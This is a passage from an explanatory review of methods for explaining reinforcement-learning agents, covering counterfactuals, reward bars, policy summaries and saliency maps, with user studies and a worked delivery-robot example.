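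The third works directly from the Q-value, without any extra learning:

chance of success ≈ ½ · log₁₀( Q(s, a) / reward for finishing ) + 1

The formula's result is limited to between 0 and 1, with anything outside that range set to the nearer limit. If finishing is worth 1 point, a Q-value of 0.621 becomes an 89.7% chance of success. The formula is convenient but only a rule of thumb. An agent that always succeeds could have a Q-value of half the final reward because the reward is far away and discounting has shrunk it. The formula would give that agent an 85% chance of success.

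Cruz and colleagues showed people four scenarios, including a robot arm that sorts objects by colour and a small humanoid robot that walks to a table. After each action, the robot explained itself with either a Q-value or a chance of success. The researchers recruited 228 people online and dropped those who finished suspiciously fast, which left 183. Of these, 84 rated their knowledge of machine learning at 2 or less out of 10, and 22 rated it at 8 or more.

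| Average usefulness rating, 0 to 10 | Q-value | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Little knowledge of machine learning | 1.94 | 7.56 |
| A lot of knowledge | 7.33 | 8.36 |

People with little knowledge also preferred answers that mentioned an alternative. They gave 7.88 to answers that compared two chances of success and 7.25 to answers that gave only one. They gave 2.50 to answers that compared two Q-values and 1.38 to answers that gave only one.

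The gap between 1.94 and 7.56 is too large to dismiss, but people only rated how useful the explanations seemed. They never had to predict anything, so we don't know whether they understood the robots better. The explanations used for comparison were also weak. One of the Q-value answers was that the robot moved east "because it has a Q-value of -0.411", which would help almost nobody. An earlier paper, *Explainable robotic systems* (2020), tried the same comparison but treated its user test as a proof of concept.

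A more basic problem is that the chance of success may not be the reason for the choice. Suppose building work lengthens the delivery robot's long route from four steps to six. That route is now worth −6 + 10 = 4, while the short one is still worth 5. The robot therefore takes the short route past the stairwell, even though its chance of success is lower there. If it explained itself as the robots in the study did, it would say that it took the short route because that route has a 90% chance of success, compared with 100% for the long one.

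The reward bars would still work in this case, because the time bar for the long route would drop to −6. The problem did not arise in the study by Cruz and colleagues, because the robot had chosen the action with the higher chance of success in all four comparisons that people rated. Designers can check for it by comparing the two rankings over many situations. Where the rankings disagree, the explanation also needs to give the number of steps, such as "90% in two steps or 100% in six".

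### Saying what would change the choice

Another way to compare the routes is to work out how different things would have to be for the robot to choose the other one. If p is the chance of a fall, the short route is worth

−2 + 10 × (1 − p) − 20p = 8 − 30p

This is more than 6 when p is less than 1/15, or about 7%. So the robot would take the short way if the risk of a fall were below 1 in 15, a rule the caretaker can understand without knowing what a point is.

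The calculation is easy here because we know every reward and every probability. For an agent that uses a neural network, a program has to search for a changed situation in which the agent would act differently. *RACCER* (2023) presents such a program. In its user study, 153 people from English-speaking countries saw such situations and then predicted the agents' actions. Those who saw RACCER's situations were right 76.19% of the time. The other group saw situations from a rival program, so the study compares the two programs but doesn't test whether people would have done worse with no explanation.

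Many different changes would usually alter a choice, but some are no use to the person asking. The delivery robot would also take the short route if the penalty for a fall were less than 10 points. Knowing this is useful to the designer, but the caretaker can't change the reward function and would find it more useful to know what change in the building would alter the route.

### Showing what would have happened

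Instead of changing the situation, a program can keep it as it is and work out where the other action would lead. van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, designed a method that starts from the person's question. For the caretaker's question, it would go roughly like this:

1. Describe situations and results in everyday terms, such as "next to the stairwell" and "falls". Programs trained to recognise these things do the translation.
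2. Turn "why not the short way?" into an alternative policy, by adding just enough to the value of the short route to make the robot prefer it. The addition fades over later steps, so the robot goes back to its own policy.
3. Simulate both policies for a number of steps.
4. Report the consequences that occur under one policy but not the other.

The caretaker might then learn that the short route would have saved two steps but could have ended in a fall. Whether the explanation mentions the fall depends on how the program handles chance. One option in the paper is to follow only the most likely course of events. On the short route, that is a safe trip, because the robot falls only one time in ten. The explanation would then mention the two steps saved but not the possible fall, which would make the robot's detour look foolish. To include rare but serious events, the program must also track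 less likely outcomes.

In a pilot survey, 82 people compared pairs of example explanations for an agent that crosses a grid with traps and a monster, chose the one that helped them more, and gave their reasons. They tended to prefer explanations of the agent's whole strategy over explanations of its next action, and more information over less. These results show only what people liked, and van der Waa and colleagues point out that the best next action was usually obvious in such a simple grid, so explaining it may have seemed trivial.

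*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) animates the alternative. Its program, COViz, makes a simulated car take its second-best action and then follow its own policy for another seven steps. People see the real car in green and the alternative as a red rectangle driving away from it.

Since nobody could watch this for every moment of a drive, COViz can also pick the most important moments. It scores each one by the gap between the values of the two final states:

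importance = | V(final state after the chosen action) − V(final state after the alternative) |

This suits motorway driving, which has no destination, better than deliveries. On the short route, the delivery robot's run ends after two steps. No more reward can follow, so the final state has a value of 0 whether the robot has delivered the parcel or fallen down the stairwell, and both outcomes would get the same score.

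In two user studies, people ranked the preferences of agents that had learned to drive differently. Those who saw both the alternative paths and reward bars did better than those who saw only one of them. Amitai and colleagues' explanation is that the paths show what would happen, while the bars show why the agent prefers one of them. That is plausible for the delivery robot too. If the caretaker watched one simulated trip on the short route, it would probably be a safe one, and the robot would seem to have made a mistake. The fall bar would correct that impression.

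### Who chooses the alternative

COViz compares the agent's choice with its second-best action, because Amitai and colleagues assume this is the most likely alternative and often the most informative one for non-specialists. The person may have a different alternative in mind, however. If the two best actions are almost the same, such as two slightly different ways round a table, the comparison will show little.

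There is also some evidence that a comparison can make things harder. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) asked people to predict the moves of an agent called Bob in a maze. The explanation was a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Some trees gave Bob's action for every position. Others gave his action only where it differed from that of a second player, Alice, and otherwise indicated that he did the same as her. People first had to memorise Alice's rule, which was to go up in one half of the maze, go down in the other, and stay put if something was in the way.

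People never did significantly better on any measure with the trees that referred to Alice. They took longer with these trees when both trees were large, and when the complete tree was smaller. Even when the tree with Alice was much shorter, people were no faster with it. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's rule in mind may have taken extra effort. They analysed results from only 51 of the 87 people they recruited, because the rest failed the practice questions, so the task may be harder for the general public than it was for those 51.

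The study explained a whole policy, so it doesn't count directly against explaining one choice by comparison, but the effort of remembering Alice's rule suggests a practical limit. A caretaker who asks "why not the short way?" already has the alternative in mind and doesn't need to learn anything before hearing the answer. When the program has to supply the alternative, it should choose one that people will recognise without instruction.

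### Naming the dangers along each route

Alabdulkarim and colleagues turn the comparison into a sentence, such as "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer". In their experiment, which also tested Q-values and heatmaps, people who read such sentences made the most correct predictions.

The sentences come from extra networks, called influence predictors, which learn alongside the agent. There is one for each source of reward, such as the goal or the stairs. If r_c is the reward from source c, the predictor learns

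U_c(s, a) = | r_c | + γ · highest U_c in the next state

The vertical bars remove any minus sign, so the number measures how strongly a source affects the agent, whether the effect is good or bad. When someone asks about another route, the program simulates both routes, averages each influence over each route, and reports which route has more of it.

This resembles reward decomposition, but the bars in a reward chart are calculated for an agent that follows its own policy, whereas an influence predictor is calculated for an agent that pursues its one source of reward, even if that source is a stairwell. With γ = 0.5, the value used for these predictors in the grid experiment, the influence of falls on the delivery robot's short route is 0.5 × 20 = 10, because a robot at E that was trying to fall could do so on its next step. On the long route it is 0.

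That 10 would be the same if the risk of an accidental fall were 1% instead of 10%. At 1%, the robot would take the short route, but the program would still report that this route is closer to danger. So the program's sentence draws attention to the stairwell, but the caretaker can't learn from it how much risk the robot will accept.

To test how well the predictors reflect the agent, Alabdulkarim and colleagues used them to guess its actions. Adding up the positive influences and subtracting the negative ones gave the right action 72% of the time, and 83% when at least one influence was fairly strong. Reward bars would always give the right action, because the agent chooses by adding them up, but designers can use influence predictors without rebuilding the agent.

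People rated the sentences 4.38 out of 5 on average for ease of understanding, compared with 3.28 for Q-values and 3.0 for the heatmap. When explaining their predictions, 71% relied on the kind of information that the sentences contained, such as which objects were dangerous. The figures were 28% for Q-values and 21% for the heatmap, and many of the people who saw those relied instead on what the agent had done before.

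The words "fear" and "feels safer" could still mislead, because they suggest emotions, which readers may take for a lasting trait. One participant asked "what makes the purple circles feel safer than the blue squares". Naming the risk, as in "blue squares end the run and take away a point", would have answered the question without suggesting emotions.

All these results come from a small grid with one goal and one kind of danger. Alabdulkarim and colleagues also wrote explanations for an agent in a game similar to Minecraft, using 15 influence predictors for things like collecting coal and making a pickaxe. For this game, they checked how closely the predictors matched the agent's values but reported no results from people. With so many influences, an explanation has to be selective, so their program picks the strongest.

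### Saying when the rewards will come

Two actions can also differ in when they pay off. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can go up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down to four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, going up has a Q-value of 3.26 and going down 3.52. These look much alike, but the rewards behind them arrive quite differently:

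| Direction | Now | 1 step later | 2 steps later | 3 steps later | 4 steps later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both directions lead to 4 points before discounting. The drone goes down because some of the points arrive sooner there.

The method can split a Q-value by time because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, which is also why reward decomposition can split it by kind. The network predicts a separate reward for each of the next several steps, plus one number for everything after that, instead of a single total. For tasks with hundreds of steps, it can group the steps in fives, for example, so that six numbers cover the next 30. Towers and colleagues retrained existing agents for three Atari games this way and report that the new agents could play about as well as ordinary ones.

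Timing can clear up a confusion that the reward bars would cause. If the delivery robot discounts future points with γ = 0.9, it takes the short route. Its bars for the two routes are then:

| Route | Delivery | Time | Falls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | +7.29 | −3.44 | 0 | 3.85 |
| Short | +8.1 | −1.9 | −1.8 | 4.4 |

The long route now has the smaller delivery bar, although a robot that takes it never loses a parcel. A caretaker could easily conclude that something goes wrong on the long route. If the chart also showed that delivery comes on the fourth step of the long route and the second step of the short one, the caretaker could see that the robot gives the long route's delivery fewer points only because it comes later.

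## Summarising a policy by showing selected behaviour

Comparing two routes explains one choice at one junction. An operator who wants to know what a system will do in situations they haven't seen needs to know about the whole policy. A policy summary shows this through a few selected clips or situations. The clips don't explain why the system acts as it does, but anyone can watch them, and designers can add reward bars, as in the driving and Ms. Pacman studies above, or saliency maps.

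The simplest way to show people a policy would be to play them a full recording of the agent at work, but most of it would be dull. A self-driving car, for example, may spend an hour in a traffic jam, and viewers might give up before anything important happened. The difficulty is in choosing which clips to show instead.

### Picking the moments with the most at stake

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, look for moments when a wrong action would cost the agent a lot. They measure the importance of a state by the gap between its best and worst Q-values:

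importance(s) = highest Q-value in s − lowest Q-value in s

Their program, also called HIGHLIGHTS, works as follows:

1. Run the trained agent in a simulator and calculate the importance of every state it enters.
2. Add the state to the summary if there is still room. If the summary is full, add it only if it is more important than the least important state already there, and drop that one.
3. Save a clip around each chosen state, so that viewers see what led up to the action and what followed.
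4. Skip the next stretch of the run, so that clips don't overlap.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of runs.

For the game Ms. Pacman, the program ran 50 games and kept five clips of 40 steps each.

The most important states often resemble one another, so all five clips could show nearly the same escape from a ghost. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary and replaces that one only if the new state is more important. This lets the summary keep less important states that differ from the rest. The designer has to supply a measure of how similar two states are.

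Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people watched summaries of two agents side by side, with the scores hidden, and chose the agent they would want to play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents for each correct choice. Everyone saw three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS clips, random clips, and clips from the start of the agent's play.

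The odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS than with the opening clips, and 2.4 times higher than with random clips. Someone who would be right half the time with the opening clips would be right 92% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS, and the equivalent rise from random clips is from 50% to 70%. The advantage over random clips was significant for only one of the three pairs of agents. The opening clips misled people most when they compared the best and worst agents, which should have been the easiest pair to tell apart. The best agent took more risks early on, and people often gave this as a reason for choosing the other one.

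In a second experiment, with 48 people, the odds of a correct choice were 3.1 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, and 5.2 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better than HIGHLIGHTS only for the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart.

In this experiment, people chose the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that a short summary can seem sufficient because viewers don't know what it left out. In both experiments, people judged which agent was better, which is easier than predicting what an agent will do next.

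### What a summary of the delivery robot leaves out

To apply the score to the delivery robot, suppose that it can turn back on the long route. Going back from L1 loses 1 point and returns the robot to J, which has a value of 6, so that action has a Q-value of 5. The same calculation gives 6 at L2 and 7 at L3.

| State | Best action | Worst action | Importance | Visits in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
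| J | Long route, 6 | Short route, 5 | 1 | Every run |
| L1 | Ahead, 7 | Back, 5 | 2 | Every run |
| L2 | Ahead, 8 | Back, 6 | 2 | Every run |
| L3 | Ahead, 9 | Back, 7 | 2 | Every run |
| E | Ahead, 6 | Into the stairwell, −21 | 27 | None |

E has by far the highest score, but the program can only choose states that the robot enters, and the trained robot never enters E. J has the lowest score of the states it does enter. A three-state summary would therefore include L1, L2 and L3, where the robot walks along a corridor, and leave out J, the junction where it turns away from the stairwell. The building is so small that the clip for L1 would probably show the turn at J, but a viewer would have no reason to see the turn as a decision.

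J has a low score because the Q-value of the short route already averages in the risk of a fall. Even the worse route loses only one point on average. The robot shows its caution by avoiding the place where a lot is at stake, so a program that looks for high stakes along its path won't find any.

Any summary made from an agent's own runs will likewise leave out the situations the agent has learned to avoid, even though a blocked corridor or a helpful passer-by could still put the robot in one. Starting some of the simulated runs at E, or changing the conditions, fixes this. With the barrier in place, the robot takes the short route, and E appears in the recordings with a score of 28.5. The label on such a clip should explain that the robot doesn't go there in normal use.

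E scores 27 because the measure compares the robot's best action with walking into a stairwell, which no sensible robot would do. Amir and Amir acknowledge that the measure may not make sense when an agent has many possible actions and would never consider the worst. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) uses a later version that subtracts the second-highest Q-value instead of the lowest. With that version, if the robot could also turn back at E, its second-best action would be worth 5 and E would score only 1, the same as J.

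Both versions rely on the agent's own estimates. A robot that had never tried turning into the stairwell might still have its starting estimate of 0 for that action, which would reduce the original score at E from 27 to 6. This may be one reason people in the first Ms. Pacman experiment clearly preferred HIGHLIGHTS clips only for the best-trained agent.

### Mixing common and rare moments

High stakes are only one reason to show a moment. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, propose several others, which they calculate from records of what the agent has done:

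- Frequent and infrequent situations are those the agent has visited most and least often.
- Certain and uncertain situations differ in how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the available actions. The measure is 0 if it always takes the same action and 1 if it takes all of them equally often.
- Minima and maxima are states whose value is no higher, or no lower, than that of any state that can come next.
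- A sequence is a likely path from a minimum to a maximum.

For the delivery robot, J is a minimum, because its value is 6 and the next state has a value of 6 or 7. L3 is a maximum. The sequence from J to L3 covers almost the whole detour, so this rule selects the junction that HIGHLIGHTS ranks last. But E is also a maximum, because no state that can follow it has a higher value. So a clip that the program selects as a favourable moment may show a robot with a one-in-ten chance of falling on its next step.

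Sequeira and Gervasio tested 11 kinds of summary with the video game Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road and then jump across a river on floating logs. One agent played well and reached level 4.6 on average. Another could see cars from too far away, which made it overcautious, and reached level 2. A third lost 10,000 points for dying in the river, twice what it gained for getting a frog home, and never got past level 1.

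The researchers recruited 82 people online and analysed the answers of 77. Each person saw six kinds of summary, with clips of all three agents side by side, and rated how far each agent could get and how much help it needed. Most summaries had four clips of about five seconds. The table shows how much the pattern of people's ratings across the three agents differed from the pattern of the agents' actual performance. A score of 0 means the patterns were the same, and 1 means they were as different as possible.

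| Clips in the summary | Error about level reached | Error about need for help |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent situations only | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent situations only | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half frequent, half infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Maxima only | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima only | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| One sequence from a minimum to a maximum | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| One clip of each of six kinds | 0.52 | 0.24 |

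Showing people only frequent situations gave them the right idea of how far the agents could get but the wrong idea of which needed help. Infrequent situations did the reverse, and a mixture worked well for both. A single sequence did nearly as well with only one clip. These scores compare average ratings without significance tests, so small differences between rows mean little.

The summary with one clip of each kind of moment did badly, although it was longer than most of the others, and people were least confident after watching it. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that the variety confused viewers and that they underrated the agents because so many of the clips showed rare or uncertain moments.

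None of the summaries explained the third agent well. It never died in the river in 2,000 test games, because it didn't jump onto the logs. People thought it needed practice everywhere, but its problem was the river. As with the delivery robot and the stairwell, the clips could not show how the agent would perform in a place it avoided.

### Choosing clips for the way a viewer will generalise

A clip shows what the agent did in one situation, and the viewer has to work out what it would do in others. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, choose situations by simulating this step. They consider two ways a viewer might go about it:

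- Copying: the viewer expects the agent to do what it did in the most similar situation they have seen.
- Inferring: the viewer works out what the agent earns points for, and then what it would do to earn them. The demonstrations chosen to teach a reward function rely on this.

For each approach, a program looks for a small set of situations that best lets a simulated viewer predict the rest of the policy. The two approaches need different clips. A viewer who copies needs to see the delivery robot at J both with and without the barrier, because the junction looks much the same either way. A viewer who infers might need only one clip if they also knew the risk of a fall.

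Lage and colleagues ran simulations on a grid, in a small Pac-Man maze and with a simulator of HIV treatment. With few exceptions, simulated viewers made much better predictions when the summary matched their approach. For the grid summaries that the researchers later showed to people, simulated viewers got 78% or 100% of the test moves right when the summary matched, and 11% or 22% when it didn't. The direction of this difference matters more than the exact figures, because the researchers had selected summaries and test moves that preserved the pattern.

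They then asked 147 people to study one summary each and predict nine of the agent's actions in new situations.

| Task | Summary for copying | Summary for inferring | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 45% correct | 33% correct | 25% correct |
| Grid | 38% correct | 37% correct | 20% correct |

In the HIV task, participants saw bar charts of blood tests with invented names for the disease and drugs. When asked how they made their predictions, 78% described some form of copying, such as looking for the most similar chart, and only one person described inferring what a treatment was for. The summary designed for copying worked significantly better.

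On the grid, 27% of participants described inferring a goal and 15% described copying, while the other answers were too vague to classify. The choice of summary made no significant difference there. Those who inferred a goal got 66% of their predictions right, compared with 27% for those who copied, but this comparison includes only 31 people.

Lage and colleagues suspect that people copy when they are unfamiliar with the subject. If so, a patient may need examples that cover the range of typical cases, while a clinician could learn more from a few cases that reveal the system's goal, though the study didn't test clinicians. Even with the better summary, people got more than half of the treatments wrong, so an operator who has watched a summary may still not be able to predict what the agent will do.

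### Showing where two agents disagree

Somebody who has to choose between two systems needs to know how they differ. Separate summaries may not help, because two good agents will often treat the same moments as important and act the same way in them. Amitai and Amir's program, DISAGREEMENTS, looks for the differences directly:

1. Run one agent, and in every state check what the other would do.
2. When the two choose different actions, let the second agent continue on its own for a few steps and record where it ends up.
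3. Put the second agent back where it split off, and carry on.
4. Swap the agents' roles and repeat.
5. Rank the disagreements by how far apart the two agents end up, measured by the difference in value between their final states. The value of a state is the sum of both agents' estimates, after rescaling them to the same range.

Viewers see both agents on the screen at once, moving apart from the point where they disagree.

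Suppose the building's manager is choosing between the usual delivery robot and one that loses only 5 points for a fall. The second robot takes the short route, which is worth 6.5 to it. The robots choose different routes at J, so every clip would show that junction and one robot going past the stairwell. But if the second robot lost 1,000 points for a fall, the program would find no disagreements unless the manager also tested both robots with the barrier in place.

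In the first of two experiments, 74 people compared three Frogger agents that all played fairly well. The best scored about 110,000 points on average, and the other two 55,000 and 50,000. In all three pairings, people who saw where the two agents disagreed identified the better one significantly more often than people who saw a separate HIGHLIGHTS summary of each agent. Many in the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the best agent was indecisive. Amitai and Amir attribute this to a single clip in which its frog jumped back and forth between logs.

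In the second experiment, 45 people watched cars on a motorway and answered questions about which agent showed each trait more strongly. Disagreements worked significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS for one pair of agents but not for the other. Much of the advantage came from a coincidence. One agent earned points for keeping its distance from other cars, but every clip in its HIGHLIGHTS summary showed it in the bottom lane, where the other agent earned points for driving.

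The disagreement clips had a similar problem. In some of them, an agent that earned points for leaving space ahead happened to be in an empty lane, so it drove fast and seemed to give distance less weight than it did. With only five clips, one coincidence can change what people conclude. People's confidence didn't differ significantly between the two methods in either experiment, so it didn't reveal these mistakes.

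### Letting people ask for the behaviour they want to see

In all these methods, the designer decides which behaviour to show. With *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025), viewers choose for themselves, using drop-down menus to describe how a clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between. Someone curious about a self-driving car could ask for clips that start in lane 1 and end in lane 4, then narrow the search to clips in which the car stays behind another vehicle throughout.

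ASQ-IT searches a library of existing recordings. An expert first chooses a set of descriptions, such as "lane 1" or "behind a car", and writes a rule for each so that a program can label every recorded moment. When a viewer submits a request, ASQ-IT translates it into temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". It then reads a recording forwards to find where a matching stretch ends, and backwards from there to find where it starts.

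The developers first let people type whatever they liked, but requests such as "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log" were too vague for a program to use. The menus solve this problem and still allow 30,000 different requests for the motorway.

In the first study, 40 people trained for about ten minutes and then answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which request would produce a given clip. The researchers excluded two people who finished too quickly. On four of the six questions, about 90% of the rest chose the right answer from four options, and they did better than chance on all six. In nearly all the mistakes, people either mixed up "behind" and "in front of" or ignored the condition on the middle of the clip. The study shows that non-specialists can learn to use the menus, but it didn't test whether they understood the car any better afterwards.

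The second study had a more realistic task, but its 13 participants were graduate students who had all taken a course in AI or machine learning. They had to find out what triggered a fault in a car's driving. In one version, the car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, after which it tried to crash into other cars. Eight students used ASQ-IT, and five watched up to 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Amitai and colleagues report that the ASQ-IT users performed better and that they formed and tested their own theories about the fault. The groups were small, so this is only a promising sign, especially for people without the students' training.

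One participant asked for clips that ended in lane 1, hoping to see the car fail. The researcher had to explain that the system only finds clips that match the request. Similarly, if the caretaker asks for clips in which the delivery robot starts at J and ends at the goal, every clip will show a successful delivery, even if the robot falls once in ten trips. To see the failures, the caretaker has to ask for clips that start at J without specifying where they end.

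If the caretaker asked for clips of the robot beside the stairwell, ASQ-IT would return nothing, because the robot never goes there. The caretaker would learn that the recordings contain no such moment, but not what the robot would do if somebody put it there, because ASQ-IT can't create new situations.

### Explaining a named pattern of behaviour

Some problems are patterns across many decisions, so a single clip can't show them, but they can be explained without explaining the whole policy. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that plays "The Final Countdown" in response to 10% of requests. Any one of those choices may be fine, so an explanation should address why the service plays the song so often.

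Rachum and colleagues propose to treat such a pattern as something that people can name, measure and ask about. They define a behaviour measure, m, as any function that turns a policy into a number:

m(π) = how strongly policy π shows the behaviour

In their examples, the designer picks a fixed set of situations and averages some feature of the agent's actions over them. The set can include situations the agent avoids, because it doesn't have to come from the agent's own runs.

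Suppose a newer delivery robot also receives the current risk of a fall as part of its state. The designers could name a behaviour "taking the stairwell route" and measure how often the robot does it at J across ten levels of risk, from 1% to 10%. The usual robot takes the stairwell route when the risk is below about 7%, which is true for six of the ten levels, so it scores 0.6. A robot that loses 1,000 points for a fall never takes that route at these levels, so it scores 0. The scores differ even though clips of the two robots' ordinary runs would look the same.

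The number lets an auditor ask a more precise question, such as why this robot scores 0.6 and not 0, but Rachum and colleagues haven't built a method for answering it. They describe how researchers could adapt three existing methods, which look for the training data behind a behaviour, the parts of the state that contribute to it, or the smallest change to the policy that would alter it. They recommend user studies for comparing future methods but don't report one of their own. It is not yet known whether non-specialists would find a score like 0.6 useful, or whether they could turn a worry about a robot into a measure without an expert's help.

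### Choosing the length and content

Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019) say in *Summarizing agent strategies* that a good summary should cover the situations that matter to the viewer, be short enough to watch, suit the viewer's purpose, and include context such as how likely each situation is. The purpose is the best place to start because it determines which clips are useful.

| What the viewer has to do | Clips to show |
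|---|---|
| Choose between two agents | Situations where they disagree |
| Judge an agent's strengths and weaknesses | Equal numbers of common and rare situations |
| Get a quick impression | One sequence from a difficult situation to a favourable one |
| Be ready to step in | Situations where a mistake would cost most, including some that the agent normally avoids |
| Track down a fault | Clips that the viewer requests |

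There is little evidence on how many clips a summary needs, because none of these experiments varied only the number of clips. Four or five short clips were enough to improve people's judgements in Ms. Pacman and Frogger. Lage and colleagues chose the size of their summaries by simulation, trying between 12 and 60 situations, but then cut the HIV summary from 24 situations to 12 to fit it on one page. A designer could start with about five clips and add more only if the extra clips change what viewers expect the agent to do.

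Each clip needs a caption explaining why it was included and how often such situations occur. Without this, viewers may give too much weight to a rare event or mistake a difficult moment for a typical one. Sequeira and Gervasio also suggest adding figures on the agent's overall performance, so that viewers can tell whether a failure in a clip is normal for that agent.

Several signs suggest that a summary is misleading:

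- The clips share a feature that has nothing to do with the agent's aims, such as the lane it happened to be in.
- Viewers keep mentioning the same clip when they explain their opinion of the agent, as they did with the indecisive frog.
- A second summary, made with a different selection rule or from new runs, leaves viewers with a different impression.
- The clips show successes and failures in very different proportions from the agent's record, and the captions don't mention it. If a robot always took the short route, three random trips would include no fall 73% of the time.
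- The situation that the viewer is worried about doesn't appear at all.

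## Showing what the agent attends to

Saliency maps mark the parts of the input that most affect an agent's output. They can help identify what made the delivery robot turn away from the short route, which a clip of the turn doesn't show. The cause may have been the stairwell, or a sign that happened to hang on the wall throughout training. Researchers use saliency maps for agents whose state is an image, and Saulières notes that most of the experiments involve Atari video games.

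### How to make a saliency map

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made their maps by changing part of the picture and measuring what happened to the output:

1. Take one frame of the game and record the network's outputs.
2. Blur a small circle of the frame and leave the rest as it was.
3. Run the network on the blurred frame and measure how far the outputs have moved.
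4. Repeat this for circles all over the frame. With centres five pixels apart, a frame of 80 by 80 pixels needs 256 blurred copies.
5. Colour each place according to the size of the change, in blue for the policy and red for the value function.

The policy network gives each action a raw score and then turns the scores into odds. The saliency of a place is

½ · sum over all actions of (score on the original frame − score on the blurred frame)²

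For the value function, the single number V replaces the scores. The researchers chose a blur because a plain grey square adds edges and colours, which might, for example, make an animal-recognition program more confident that it has found an elephant.

Saulières lists two other approaches. One calculates how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, but Greydanus and colleagues found the resulting maps hard to read. The other uses attention mechanisms, components of some networks that give more weight to certain parts of the input.

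So far, the delivery robot's state has been just its position, so there is no image to colour. Suppose a newer model receives a picture of the floor from a ceiling camera, and its Q-values at junction J are still 6 and 5. Blurring the stairwell removes the predicted fall and raises the short route's Q-value to 8. Blurring the goal lowers the Q-values of both routes. The table uses these invented Q-values in place of the raw scores.

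| Blurred part | Long route | Short route | Saliency | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 5 | – | Long |
| Stairwell | 6 | 8 | 4.5 | Short |
| Goal | 2 | 1 | 16 | Long |
| Pot plant | 6 | 5 | 0 | Long |

The goal is by far the brightest place on this map, but hiding it doesn't change the agent's route. Only hiding the stairwell does. The formula for brightness adds up the changes in the values of all the actions, so a place also looks bright when hiding it lowers every action's value by the same amount.

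### What people see in the maps

A map of what an agent attends to can change an expert's mind about it. Greydanus and colleagues trained an agent that beat the built-in opponent at Pong, a simple tennis game, more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. After watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But as the ball approached, little on the map was bright except the agent's own paddle, and even the ball was dark. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked against this predictable opponent.

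That is plausible, but the map alone can't prove it. The blur covers only the latest frame, and this agent also had a memory of earlier ones. It might have been able to predict the ball's path from those.

A bright area is one where blurring that part of the frame would change the network's output. A non-specialist will probably think the agent is looking there, as a player looks at a ball, which is misleading because the network processes the whole frame at every step. A dark area may still contain something the agent used a moment earlier.

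Greydanus and colleagues also tested whether maps could help non-experts find a hidden flaw. They added pixels at the top of each frame to show the move a strong agent would make. One agent learned to follow these hints. A control agent trained with meaningless hints, so it had to use the game itself. Nobody on the team could tell the two agents apart by watching them play.

The researchers showed 31 students videos of both agents playing Breakout, first without maps and then with them. The share who thought the control agent had the more robust strategy rose from 35.5% (11 students) to 58.1% (18 students). With the maps, 67.7% correctly said that the other agent relied mainly on the hint pixels. Some of the improvement could come from a second viewing, though this seems unlikely to explain much of it because the agents looked so alike. The flaw was also unusually easy to show on a map, since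 the hints had a fixed place on the screen and were not part of the game.

### Changing the game to check a claim

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall, and the ball then bounces along the top and destroys many bricks at once. The tunnel tends to be bright on saliency maps, but this alone does not show that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels.

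*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how often researchers make such claims and how well they test them. In a pool of 90 papers, 11 used saliency maps as evidence for claims about agents, making 46 claims in total. All 46 treated bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence. Some claims were impossible to test, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

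Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own, based on maps of agents playing Breakout and Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. They used versions of the games in which they could move objects or change the score, rather than blurring pixels. The game would never produce a blurred frame, so the network's response to one may not mean much, but a frame with the bricks moved is still a normal frame.

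| Claim | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent aims at tunnels | They moved the bricks, including the tunnel, to the left or right | The tunnel was fainter after a move to the left and brighter after a move to the right |
| The agent uses the displayed score to guide its route | They reset the score, made it random, froze it or made it count down | The agent's rewards fell by different amounts, but the brightness of the score followed much the same pattern |
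| The agent recognises enemies nearby and avoids them | They moved enemies closer and further away | Brightness had almost no relation to distance |

None of the three claims held up. If the agent had recognised tunnels as such, the tunnel should have been about equally bright wherever it was, but its brightness depended on its location.

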